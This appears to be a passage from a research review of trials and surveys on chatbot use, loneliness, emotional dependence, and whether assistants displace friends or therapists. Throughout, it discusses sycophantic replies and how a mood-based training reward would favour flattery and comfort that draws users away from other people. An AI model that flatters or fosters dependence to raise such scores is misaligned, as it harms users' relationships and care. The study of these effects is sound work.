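The other month-long trial used ChatGPT itself. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI had people talk with it for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. They recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished. Each person used one of three versions (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and received one of three instructions (discuss a set personal topic each day, discuss a set impersonal topic, or talk about anything), making nine conditions with about 109 people in each.

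The outcomes were loneliness, socializing with real people, problematic use and emotional dependence. The dependence scale covers both distress at separation from the chatbot and a felt need for it, so it measures emotional dependence more closely than the Oxford trial's weekly question about sadness.

In the latest version of the paper, the conditions had no significant effect on any of these outcomes. In the March 2025 version, Fang and colleagues reported less loneliness and dependence among people who used voice, after adjusting for how long they talked. They also reported that people talked for 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 with text. Adjusting for something the treatment changes can create differences between groups that randomization had made comparable, so the latest version's result is the better guide.

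It isn't clear that this contradicts the Oxford trial, because the versions of ChatGPT may not have differed much in warmth. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, ran automated classifiers over conversations from the ChatGPT trial to look for emotional signs such as pet names and personal questions. The engaging voice produced more of these than the neutral voice, but plain text produced more than either. The researchers also first measured dependence at the end of the first week, so any dependence that formed in the first few days would have counted as part of a person's starting level.

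Participants averaged 5.3 minutes of use a day, and the heaviest user averaged nearly 28. Regardless of their assigned condition, those who chose to talk more ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. Usage time was not randomly assigned, so people whose month was going badly may have talked to ChatGPT more for that reason. Adjusting for how they felt on the first day doesn't rule this out.

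Phang and colleagues found that people who had less social contact at the start later used ChatGPT slightly more (a correlation of −0.09 between contact and use). Heavier use was correlated with a larger fall in contact (−0.22). Squaring −0.22 gives about 0.05, so differences in use account for only about 5% of the variation in how people's social contact changed. The fall was clearest among the heaviest users, whose dependence also rose.

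Across the whole group, participants ended the month less lonely but also socializing less, though both changes were tiny. An assistant that displaced people's friends while keeping them content would produce that combination. The trial had no group without a chatbot, however, and Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

### The heaviest users

Phang and colleagues also studied ordinary use of ChatGPT by running classifiers on more than 3 million conversations, without any person reading them. They focused on heavy users of voice mode and followed about 6,000 of them for three months. Most of these users rarely or never showed the emotional signs that the classifiers detect. The top tenth showed them regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations.

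For most users, signs of dependence stayed level or declined over the months, and they increased only for a minority. If use itself caused dependence in most people, the signs should have become more common. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the model or a change in the minority's lives had caused the increase.

They also received 4,076 survey replies. Heavy users were slightly more likely than others to think of ChatGPT as a friend and to be upset by changes to its voice or personality, though only a minority in either group called it a friend. The survey was optional and appeared only on the website, while voice mode had started out on phones, so it may have missed many of the people it was meant for.

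Because emotional use is concentrated in a few people, harm to them would be hard to see in a company's average scores. If 2% of users became dependent and their wellbeing fell by 10 points, the average across all users would fall by only 0.2 points.

### Relief from loneliness

The best experimental evidence that AI companions can comfort people comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024). In one experiment, people spent 15 minutes chatting with an AI companion, chatting with another person, using YouTube or doing nothing. Loneliness fell by about 7 points on a 100-point scale in both chat groups, did not change significantly with YouTube, and rose by 5 points among those who did nothing. The other person was a stranger taking part in the same online study, so the experiment doesn't show that an AI relieves loneliness as well as a friend does.

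In a longer experiment, people chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. Their average loneliness score fell from 36.6 before a chat to 30.7 afterwards, and the drop was about as large on the last day as on the second. On four of the seven days, people who had just finished a chat were significantly less lonely than a control group who didn't chat and just reported their loneliness once a day.

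But the control group's loneliness also fell, by about 1.4 points a day, and the chatbot users improved no faster from one day to the next. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that both groups may have found the daily check-ins supportive. So the companion relieved loneliness each day, but the relief did not build up. A developer who rewarded the change in loneliness during each chat would still have credited the chatbot with about 41 points per person over the week (7 × 5.9).

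In an article by Schoenberger, the marketing scholar Hermann calls this work the first rigorous causal evidence that AI companions can deliver "momentary relief from loneliness". "Momentary" seems right, because De Freitas and colleagues leave open what happens over longer periods.

Another of their experiments shows how much the relief depends on the chatbot's manner. Nearly 1,400 people talked for 15 minutes with GPT-4 under one of three sets of instructions. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points when the instructions were to be a caring companion, and by 2.1 when they were to be a formal assistant that gave no emotional responses. A version that could help only with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion brought no relief. The biggest difference was in whether people felt heard, which they rated at 71 out of 100 with the companion and 25 with the formal assistant. Rewarding a model for relieving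 loneliness would therefore strongly favour the caring manner.

The caring manner still has value, because feeling heard is a large part of what people want from each other, and 8.7 points of relief is worth having on a bad evening. It is unclear whether it benefits the person's life beyond that evening.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a research review, describes the relief that companions provide as temporary, and cites a study in which a random human peer reduced loneliness over time more than a highly supportive chatbot did. It also cites a study in which word games had proved more habit-forming than the AI companion four weeks after the study ended, which is a reason for caution about calling these products inherently addictive.

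Some apps built to improve wellbeing may do better. The same review cites *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a randomized trial that found gains over six weeks with one such app, Flourish. Cachia and Zhao work for the company that makes Flourish and sit on its board, and De Freitas, another author, advises the company and owns shares in it. The authors who led recruitment and data collection declared no conflicts. Independent researchers would need to repeat the trial, and even if they found the same gains, that wouldn't show that a general-purpose assistant has the same effect as a specialised app.

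### Comparison groups and longer periods

The trials' results conflict partly because De Freitas and colleagues compared a chatbot with no chatbot, while the month-long trials mainly compared one chatbot with another.

| Trial | Length | What the researchers compared | Group without a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues, single session | 15 minutes | An AI companion, a stranger, YouTube and doing nothing | Yes |
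| De Freitas and colleagues, one week | 7 days | A daily chat and a daily survey | Yes |
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | Warmer and colder versions of one model | No, but a separate trial had one session only |
| Fang and colleagues | 28 days | Text and two voices, with three kinds of topic | No |
| Zhao and colleagues | 14 days | Two weeks and one day without AI assistants | Yes, for the two weeks |

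The findings are compatible. Chatting for 15 minutes can do more for someone than sitting alone, even if a warm chatbot does no more for their health over a month than a cold one.

Zhao and colleagues came closest to testing whether use itself does harm. They randomly assigned participants to have a browser extension block their access to AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The 14-day group became less lonely, which supports the view that the link between heavy use and loneliness in the ChatGPT trial is at least partly causal.

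However, participants knew which group they were in and may have guessed what the researchers expected. They had also agreed to give up AI for $40 a week. People who depend on an assistant for comfort might well refuse, so the trial probably left out many of the people of most interest.

Evidence from longer observation is less certain. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of the companion app Character.AI twice, about a year apart, and found that sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing. Only 439 of the 1,182 people answered the second survey, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots. The researchers adjusted for dropout statistically, but such adjustments depend on assumptions about why people left. People who were already becoming unhappier may also have been more likely to keep using the app.

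*Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* (Petrova, 2026) reports a different result, published in *Psychology & Marketing*, that companions can improve users' mental health while possibly harming their offline relationships. If this result holds up, it would be a bigger problem for a wellbeing reward than the Character.AI result, because a developer can at least notice something is wrong when the score falls.

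An assistant can also affect people's lives after the conversation ends. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes a study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people had 20-minute conversations with an AI and later reported following its advice on matters such as health, careers and relationships. Luettgau is at the UK AI Security Institute and was one of Kirk's co-authors. *Tailored to you* also cites an experiment in which few people adopted moral advice that came with a bad justification. But some users may well act on the one-sided relationship advice that Sharma and colleagues found in some conversations with Claude.

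## Whether assistants displace friends and family

People who use chatbots for company tend to have fewer people around them. The chatbot may be displacing friends and family, or users may be making up for company they already lacked. Psychologists have argued over the same two hypotheses since the 1990s, first about the internet and then about social media.

| What researchers do | What displacement predicts | What compensation predicts |
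|---|---|---|
| Give people a chatbot to confide in | They confide in other people less | They feel less lonely, and their contact with others stays the same |
| Take the chatbot away | They see more of other people | They feel lonelier and see nobody new |
| Compare people with many and few ties | Well-connected people have the most to lose | Isolated people gain the most |

Both hypotheses can be true of different people, and there are other possibilities. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* (Hu, 2026) describes enhancement, in which people with good support benefit most because they can take what they worked out with the AI to someone they know. Zhao and colleagues point out that an assistant might also leave people more time for friends by speeding up their work.

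Some experiments have measured whom people say they would confide in, and others have measured how people feel about the company they have. Displacement requires a change in what people do, though a change in preference or feeling could lead to it.

### Whom people say they would confide in

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports how people's choice of confidant changed during the 28-day ChatGPT trial. At the start and end, 981 participants said whether they would choose to talk to an AI about personal issues and, separately, whether they would choose a human.

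| Assigned topic | Would choose an AI | Would choose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Anything they liked | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Shi and colleagues' earlier paper on how people stumble into AI support describes the changes in the personal group as an 11.6% increase for AI and a 10.3% decrease for humans. Those figures are percentage points. In relative terms, the share who would choose an AI rose by 37%, and the share who would choose a human fell by 12%.

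At the end of the month, 72% of the personal group would still have chosen a human. At least 15% said yes to both a human and an AI, so people can gain an AI confidant without giving up a human one.

The comparison between topics also has a weakness. At the start of the trial, 31.6% of the personal group would have chosen an AI, against 20.2% of the impersonal group. Random assignment would rarely produce so wide a gap in groups of around 330 people. The analysis excludes more than half of those who enrolled, mostly because they missed tasks or surveys. People who disliked discussing their lives with a chatbot may have dropped out of the personal group. Shi and colleagues still found a difference between topics after adjusting for people's initial preference for AI, but that adjustment can't fully correct for differences in who stayed.

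The shift correlated with how ChatGPT replied. People whose feelings it validated more often were more likely to choose an AI at the end, with the odds about doubling for each standard deviation of validation. People who received more expressions of empathy were also less likely to choose a human. If the replies caused these changes, rewarding an assistant for improving users' mood would favour replies that draw people away from human confidants. But people with more troubles to share also receive more validation, and they may have been moving toward AI anyway.

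Shi and colleagues also ran two experiments, one with GPT-4o and one with Claude Opus 4.6. Participants recalled a recent emotional experience and chose whether to share it with the AI or with another participant, who was a stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one or the other, regardless of preference, for five minutes of messaging. About two thirds of people wanted the AI, and those people expected a stranger to judge them much more.

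People rated the AI clearly above the stranger only if they had asked for the AI. An automated grader found the AI's replies equally empathetic whether or not people had asked for it, so wanting the AI seems to have affected how people reacted to its replies.

After the conversation, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger. Shi and colleagues conclude that using AI for support makes people more likely to use it again. Going by the group sizes in their paper, however, most of the difference came from people who talked to a human and changed their minds. Among people assigned to a stranger, the share who wanted an AI fell from 62.2% before the conversation to 45.5% after it, while among those assigned to the AI it rose only slightly, from 67.7% to 70.1%.

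After five minutes with a stranger, those people had found the stranger much less judgmental than they feared, although the ones who had asked for a human received less emotional support than they had hoped for. If an assistant displaces conversations like these, part of the harm may be that its users never learn that other people are less judgmental than they expect. In the month-long trial, which offered no human partner, people did drift toward AI.

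### How human company compares with flattery

An assistant could also make human company less satisfying to people who still prefer it. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues tested this in five studies with 3,075 US adults (*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, 2026). They instructed GPT-4o to agree with users and support their views, and compared it with a neutral version. They made the neutral version by having the model strip the validating language from each reply in a second pass.

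In the opening survey, people said they wanted understanding and reassurance more from those close to them than from an AI. Other participants then discussed a personal situation with one of the two AI versions. Those who used the sycophantic version nonetheless felt more understood and reassured than those who used the other, though they did not find it more informative.

The researchers then asked 592 people to name someone they would normally go to for advice. Each person discussed their situation with one version of the AI and predicted how a conversation with the person they had named would go. Those who had used the sycophantic version expected to need more effort to be understood (by 0.18 standard deviations) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (by 0.26). Both differences are small. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one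 who had used the sycophantic version would expect more effort about 55% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

Whether an assistant displaces friends may depend more on whether people feel they have talked enough than on how much effort they expect talking to a friend to take. Someone who feels finished with a problem has no reason to call a friend about it. But a friend who has already heard about the same quarrel several times may be glad not to hear about it again.

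In the longest of the studies, 1,364 people joined one of four groups for three weeks. People in three of the groups had twelve conversations about personal dilemmas with an AI, which was sycophantic in one group, neutral in another and challenging in the third. The fourth group had no conversations. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the neutral AI felt 0.56 points less understood by it than by the people in their lives. The gap was 0.13 points for those who talked to the sycophantic AI. The sycophantic group also moved closer to treating the AI as an equal source of advice, and this shift was no larger among people with weak social ties.

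People who used the sycophantic version rated their satisfaction with real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who used the neutral version. But they did not spend less time with others or feel less understood by them. Ibrahim and colleagues think the AI lowered people's satisfaction by coming so close to what friends and family offer. They also considered whether flattery had turned people against whoever they had quarrelled with, but in a separate experiment with 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation did not make participants blame the other person more.

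The 5.70 comes from people using a neutral AI, so the comparison can't show whether flattery lowered satisfaction or the neutral version raised it. The researchers registered satisfaction as an exploratory measure. They chose dilemmas in which the user was considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Flattery differs most from neutral advice in such cases, and its effect is probably smaller when someone just wants to talk about their day.

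A developer relying on wellbeing scores would have no more reason to avoid flattery than to avoid warmth in the month-long UK trial. In the three-week study, people felt better after sycophantic conversations than after neutral ones, but their emotional wellbeing over the whole period did not differ. To detect the downside, the developer would have to ask how satisfied people were with their other relationships.

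Giving users a choice of styles would not help much either. In the final study, 500 people had short conversations with unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions, then picked the one they most wanted to keep talking to. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

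The claim in *Psychology & Marketing* that AI companions help people's mental health but harm their offline relationships has weaker support. *Emotionally intelligent AI chatbots improve mental health but destroy real-world social ties* (Petrova, 2026) describes the research behind it, by Shaphali Gupta and two colleagues. They first read hundreds of online posts by chatbot users, some of whom admitted to neglecting their friends. They then asked 167 students to imagine feeling lonely and chatting with a bot that was either very empathetic or rather generic, and to rate how they expected to feel. Another 350 students answered similar questions, some of whom pictured the bot sitting in their room through augmented reality.

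The students expected the empathetic bot to do more for their mood and to leave them less connected to other people. Picturing the bot in the room strengthened both expectations. But these experiments recorded students' predictions about an imaginary conversation, and people often misjudge how they would feel. The posts come from real users, but they can't show how common the neglect is or whether the chatbot caused it.

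### Two weeks without an assistant

The trial by Zhao and colleagues is the best evidence on what people do, because the researchers took AI away from established users and regularly asked them about their contact with others. All 625 participants used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. Those who gave up AI for 14 days met others in person more often (by 0.18 standard deviations) and interacted with more people each day (by 0.15) than those who gave it up for one day. The latter difference grew over the fortnight.

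The same people became less lonely, by 0.10 standard deviations, and reported slightly more social support. The time they spent socialising did not rise significantly over the two weeks as a whole, although the gap between the two groups grew from day to day. All these effects are small. On the 20-item UCLA loneliness scale, which runs from 20 to 80 and often has a standard deviation of about 10 points, a change of 0.10 standard deviations would be about one point.

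Neither emotional state nor general wellbeing changed significantly. If a developer had been scoring the assistant on one of those measures, people would have given about the same scores with the assistant as without it, even though they saw less of others when they had it. Training on those scores would have done almost nothing to reduce the displacement. A loneliness scale and the Lubben scale, which Zhao and colleagues adapted to measure support, would each have shown a small difference, but a developer who wanted to measure wellbeing would be unlikely to choose the Lubben scale.

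Two weeks after the trial ended, the 14-day group's emotional state was 0.08 standard deviations better than the other group's. This difference was not statistically significant, but it may still be real. The paper's statistics imply a margin of error from about −0.07 to +0.22, and a gain at the top of that range would be larger than the drop in loneliness. A company with millions of users might therefore find that the loss of contact does affect people's mood slightly.

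#### Displacement by practical help

About 84% of these people said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations that the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Their written answers help explain how giving up a work tool could make someone less lonely. Some had asked relatives for recipes or thought up ideas with colleagues instead of asking an AI. About 8% of the answers mentioned this kind of substitution, and 19% described seeking out more contact in general. Others attributed the change to having more free time or paying more attention during conversations. About 42% reported little or no change.

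Practical questions often lead to other conversation. A man who asks his neighbour how to bleed a radiator may also hear about her holiday, and she may ask him for a favour the next week. If he asks an assistant instead, they miss the chance for this contact without noticing it.

In this trial, an assistant seems to have displaced some human contact just by being useful. The third premise of the argument about wellbeing rewards, that emotional dependence weakens people's outside supports, therefore covers only part of the problem. A developer could train all the warmth out of a model and still leave the rest. The small share of emotional conversations isn't reassuring either, because practical conversations can also displace human contact.

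Any assistant that answers questions well will save people from asking each other, so some displacement would happen even without a wellbeing reward. Such a reward could add to the displacement by making the assistant more comforting. It would do little to correct the displacement, for the same reason that the scores hardly moved in the trial.

The trial does not support the more hopeful idea that AI frees time for friends. Without AI, people did not work significantly longer, and they spent more time with other people.

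#### Doubts about the trial

People who have just been told to stop using AI may notice their conversations more and count more of them. But if they had mainly been trying to please the researchers, they would probably have reported a better mood too.

The bonus for staying off AI also differed, at $80 for two weeks and $5.71 for one day. This may be why only 14% of the 14-day group missed the final survey, compared with 26% of the one-day group. The results were similar when Zhao and colleagues adjusted for dropout, but they could only adjust for what they knew about the people who left. About a fifth of those who finished in the 14-day group had used AI anyway, which probably reduced the measured effects.

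The follow-up is harder to interpret. Two weeks after everyone could use AI again, the 14-day group was still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations. Its members said they were using AI less, but the ChatGPT records some of them shared showed no significant difference. If the assistant had been displacing friends and family, loneliness should have begun to rise again once it was available. Perhaps participants had revived friendships that lasted, or perhaps the groups differed because of who answered the follow-up.

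Losing an assistant also doesn't exactly reverse the effects of gaining one. A person who suddenly loses it may ask a relative for a recipe because that is the easiest substitute, but might return to cookbooks after a few months. The effect on loneliness was larger for people who had had a ChatGPT account for longer, and did not depend on how much time they spent using it each day. This would fit a slow change in habits, but early adopters may differ from later ones in other ways.

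### What a person adds

Displacement does more harm when the lost conversation would have helped more than the chatbot did. Li's *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* compared the two among 296 students in their first term at university, when many people have left their old friends behind. For two weeks, each student texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI or wrote one sentence a day in a journal.

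404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a peer and about 2% among those who texted the chatbot, which was no better than journaling. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o mini, with instructions to listen actively, show empathy and be a supportive friend. Students sent eight to ten messages a day to either kind of partner, so the peers' advantage did not come from more messages. The researchers had expected the chatbot to help about as much as a fellow student, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026).

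The advantage may have come partly from the students gaining someone at their own university whom they could later meet. Another reason, the psychologist Nicholas Epley suggests in Fortune (2026), is that talking to a chatbot doesn't give people the sense of being known by another person. Yet people who used the sycophantic AI in the three-week study felt almost as understood by it as by their friends and family. Feeling understood during a conversation may still differ from knowing that someone will think of you the next day.

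The texting trial estimates what a student loses if a chatbot replaces a person, but not how often that happens. The students with the chatbot did not become lonelier over the two weeks. A new student awake at two in the morning may have nobody to text. The researchers supplied the peers in the trial, but a university would have to organise this itself.

### Evidence for compensation

Surveys give the compensation hypothesis some support, though their results differ on whether compensating works. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 US adults who used Character.AI. About 12% named companionship as their main reason for using it, and people with fewer close ties were slightly more likely to give this reason, as one would expect if lonely people seek out the app.

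Zhang and colleagues found no sign that the app made up for missing friends, since having few friends did not seem to matter less to people who used it for company. People who used chatbots for companionship reported lower wellbeing than other users, especially if they confided a great deal. Heavy use in general went with higher wellbeing, so the purpose seems to matter more than the amount. A later survey of Character.AI users, *Living with AI Companions*, found that those who engaged more with chatbots spent less time with people in person. The researchers measured both at the same time, so either one could have led to the other.

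*Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, the survey of 427 people in Guangzhou, suggests the opposite. The 168 respondents who used AI for company scored about 1.2 points lower than the others on a three-question loneliness scale that usually runs from 3 to 9, after adjustment for health, household and similar circumstances. The difference was 1.6 points for people with relatively few human ties and 0.7 for people with relatively many, as compensation predicts. Among the people who used AI for company, those who depended on it more were lonelier.

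These respondents were not a random sample. Older people who try talking to an AI may be more curious or outgoing than those who don't, which could account for some of the difference. The respondents also answered only once, so their answers don't show whether dependence makes people lonelier or the loneliest people become the most dependent.

Hu surveyed 1,200 students at Chinese vocational colleges three times, about eight weeks apart, and found the reverse of the Guangzhou pattern. Students who felt supported by AI were less lonely at the next survey only if they had also begun the term with strong support from other people. That fits enhancement better than compensation. Feeling supported by AI also predicted more social anxiety later. Hu did not measure how often the students saw other people, and he warns against treating the anxiety as proof that AI had replaced human contact.

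The surveys may disagree because their respondents had different alternatives to an assistant. Without one, a retired man whose friends have died might spend the evening in silence, while a student in a hall of residence might talk to the person in the next room. An assistant can displace more company where company is easy to find. This would also help to explain why participants in Zhao and colleagues' trial saw more people once the assistant was gone, since many had colleagues and relatives to ask. Even in that trial, about 9% of the written answers described social lives that had become worse or changed in mixed ways. A few isolated people could have missed the assistant badly without changing the average much.

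## Whether assistants displace professional help

Losing a doctor or therapist differs from losing company, because clinicians do work that a good listener does not. A friend will probably offer sympathy to someone who feels low and tired. A doctor may also order a blood test, since an underactive thyroid can cause both symptoms. A psychiatrist will ask about past weeks of unusual energy and little sleep, which suggest bipolar disorder, a condition treated differently from ordinary depression. Clinicians who see a patient regularly can notice a decline that the patient has got used to, and they can arrange urgent care in a crisis. An assistant can ask many of the same questions, but it can't take blood, prescribe medicine or send help to someone's home.

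Relief from an assistant could delay a first appointment, because people often seek help when they can no longer stand how they feel. Suppose a woman's distress reaches 8 out of 10 every evening, and she would call her doctor if it kept staying there until bedtime. Talking to the assistant brings it down to 5 by bedtime, so she doesn't call, and the next evening it is back at 8. If her low mood would have passed anyway, she has avoided an appointment she didn't need. But some conditions get harder to treat with time, and in psychosis, for example, longer delays before treatment tend to go with worse outcomes.

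Relief from an assistant could also lead someone to end treatment early. A man with obsessive-compulsive disorder may ask repeatedly whether he left the stove on. Reassurance calms him briefly but strengthens the urge to ask, so therapists teach patients to seek less of it and families to give less. If an assistant reassured him at any hour, he would report a better mood each time, even though the reassurance was working against his treatment. He might reasonably conclude that the assistant was helping him more than his therapist, and stop treatment.

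### Fewer visits or more

In *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,805 US adults aged 18 to 49 in October 2025, and 35% said they used AI for mental health concerns in a typical week. Of these users, 511 had seen a mental health professional at some point. The researchers asked them whether they had gone less often, more often or about the same since they began using AI for this purpose.

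| AI users who had ever seen a professional | Less often | Same | More often |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (511) | 28.4% | 57.3% | 14.3% |
| Now in counselling (172) | 15.7% | 58.7% | 25.6% |
| In counselling only in the past (339) | 34.8% | 56.6% | 8.6% |
| Heavy AI users (83) | 50.6% | 37.3% | 12.0% |
| Other AI users (428) | 24.1% | 61.2% | 14.7% |

Overall, twice as many people reported fewer visits as reported more. Among people now in counselling, more reported an increase than a decrease, but that comparison is biased in AI's favour. It leaves out anyone who gave up counselling after taking up AI, since they are in the "only in the past" row, and it includes anyone who recently started or returned to counselling. The figures for the whole group are therefore safer to rely on.

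Even those figures don't show that AI caused the change. People would also report fewer visits if their therapy had ended as planned or they had lost their insurance. Half of the heavy users reported fewer visits, which could mean that heavy use replaces therapy or that people whose therapy has ended bring more of their problems to AI. The answers also rely on memory, and the sample came from a commercial panel that doesn't represent the country.

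Heavy users did not seem to have turned against professionals. Their opinion of human counselling was about the same as everyone else's, but they rated AI help as highly as human counselling. *AI Chatbots or Human Therapists?* (2025) found that people who believed therapists could give emotional support were more likely to intend to see one. Someone who believes this could still skip the appointment if they think they can get the same support at home for free.

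In a nationally representative poll by KFF (2026), a US health policy organisation, about 16% of adults had used AI for mental health information or advice in the past year, and 42% of those said they had later followed up with a mental health professional. Many of the other 58% may have only wanted help coping with a stressful week, which doesn't require professional care. AI displaces professional help only for users who would have seen a professional without it and now don't. If that were true of 10 of every 100 users, the displacement rate would be 10%, even though 58% did not follow up. The poll data can't be used to estimate the actual rate. The poll also found that 7% of all adults said they had used AI to help decide whether to seek professional care.

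### People who could not get help, and people who would not ask

An assistant doesn't displace professional help for people who couldn't have got that help anyway. In the KFF poll, 30% of uninsured adults had used AI for mental health advice, compared with 14% of insured adults. Part of that gap reflects age, because young adults are less likely to be insured and more inclined to use AI. But some of the uninsured users had probably looked for a professional and found that they couldn't afford one. Without an assistant, they would have had only help from friends or no help at all.

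People with serious mental health problems cite concerns about how others will react more often than cost or waiting lists as reasons for turning to AI. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 US adults who had used AI for emotional support and had recent mental health problems. About half had had suicidal thoughts in the past year, and 71% were currently in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both. The most common reason for turning to AI was not wanting to burden or worry another person (62%), followed by fear of being judged or misunderstood (53%). Fewer said they couldn't afford professional support (31%) or couldn't get it soon enough (29%). The survey listed more reasons related to other people than to access, which may have tilted the results somewhat.

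Some people had access to a professional but were afraid to be candid. About one in five feared what might happen if they were. One participant was caring for a husband with Alzheimer's disease and worried that nobody would look after him if the participant were hospitalized. Another 28% had judged that their problem wasn't serious enough for professional help. An assistant may do the most harm to this group if it makes a serious problem feel smaller, because they could have booked an appointment but chose not to.

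Participants in care mostly used AI alongside it, while those not in care more often used it in place of care they would otherwise have sought. But a majority of both groups said AI had replaced some care. For 16%, AI was the only support they used, and 70% of those people had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. Varadarajan and colleagues say their data can't show whether AI displaced other support or was used where there was none.

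A wellbeing score would probably not have identified the people at most risk, because participants with suicidal thoughts reported about as much benefit from AI as the others. But they also reported more reliance on it and more harmful behaviour by it, such as encouraging something dangerous or discouraging them from talking to other people.

### Using an assistant alongside treatment

Young people who see a doctor about their mental health are more likely than others to ask AI about it. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 for *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health*. Of those who had talked to a physician about their mental health in the past six months, 28% had at some point asked a chatbot for advice on it. The rate for everyone else works out to about 17%. One might expect the reverse if chatbots were mainly replacing doctors, but people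 in distress have more reason to use both, which could hide a fair amount of replacement.

Patients use AI between appointments in ways that could help their treatment. One participant in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues organised their thoughts with AI before therapy sessions, but also found it hard to stop using it. Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI* reports that 77% of US psychologists in a 2026 American Psychological Association survey said their patients used AI, often to support their care. Students quoted in *Exploring Student Perceptions of Generative AI Therapists and Their Benefits and Challenges* thought a chatbot might help other people "build up the courage to talk to someone", but they were not describing their own experience.

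Many patients don't tell their therapist that they use a chatbot for support. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (Bernaerts, Buelens et al., 2026) surveyed 73 Belgian psychology students who had used chatbots for this purpose. Of the 42 who were or had been in treatment, 35 had not told their therapist or counsellor. In the American survey of young people, 63% of users had told nobody. A therapist who doesn't know about the assistant can't correct its bad advice. They may also misread the questionnaires that patients fill in before sessions, mistaking comfort from a recent chat for progress in therapy.

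In *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, Diel, Weber and colleagues (2026) questioned 812 people on their first visit to a psychotherapy clinic at a German university hospital. About 30% had consulted a chatbot about their mental health, and they generally rated it well. But of the 121 who had used one in what they considered a personal crisis, 82 said it hadn't helped.

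The clinic could only question people who had come to it. The sample therefore excluded people who stayed at home because a chatbot had comforted them, as well as people it had helped so much that they no longer needed treatment. People the chatbot had not helped may be overrepresented as a result. Surveys of patients generally have this problem, so they are poorly suited to detecting delayed first appointments.

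### The missing comparison

These surveys don't show what the same people would have done without an assistant. To find out, researchers could recruit people with new symptoms who have access to a professional, randomly give some of them an assistant and follow everyone's medical records for a year. They would count the days until a first appointment, the sessions people attended and the treatments they dropped, and check whether those who didn't seek care got better anyway. Everyone in the study would have to be free to seek care, with a person on hand for emergencies.

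The randomized trials of assistants so far have mostly measured things other than the use of professional help. Zhao and colleagues counted social contacts when they took AI away for two weeks, which is too short for most people to get an appointment. In the ChatGPT trial that Shi and colleagues drew on, participants reported whether they would talk to "a human" about personal issues, a term that includes relatives as well as therapists. *Privacy assurances and professional-boundary warnings in generative AI mental health chatbots* reports a more relevant experiment, which uses invented scenarios to study trust in chatbots and professional help-seeking. Scenarios can test whether a warning changes what people intend to do, but many people who intend to see a therapist never book an appointment.

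Nor do the surveys compare assistants trained with and without a wellbeing reward.

### A chatbot built to refer people

One chatbot appears to have brought more people into treatment. England's National Health Service offers talking therapies for anxiety and depression, and people can refer themselves without seeing a doctor first. Some local services added a chatbot called Limbic Access to their websites to take these referrals. In 2024, Habicht and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* that referrals rose by 15% at 14 services that used it, compared with 6% at 14 similar services without it. The increase was especially large among some minority groups, including Black and Asian people.

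The services had not adopted the chatbot at random, and several of the researchers worked for the company that makes it. A referral is also only the start of treatment. Still, the result is good evidence that people will tell a chatbot about their distress and then see a human being.

Limbic Access had a much narrower job than a general-purpose assistant. It asked about the person's symptoms, collected the information the clinic needed and passed it to staff. Its job was done when the referral was complete, so a conversation could succeed even if the person felt no better at the end of it. An assistant rewarded for improving mood would get no reward for the same conversation.

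A developer could have the assistant recommend professional help more often, but that may achieve little by itself. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 89% of participants had received such a suggestion from AI, and they strongly approved of it. Yet people who received it more often were no more likely to report contacting a professional. Suggestions to talk to a friend, relative or peer were associated with more contact with trusted people, and were more closely linked to contacting professionals than the professional referrals were. These are correlations, and people who have supportive friends may simply give AI more occasion to mention them. But the pattern fits the reasons participants gave for using AI, such as being afraid of being a burden or having nobody to look after a sick husband, which a professional's phone number does not address.

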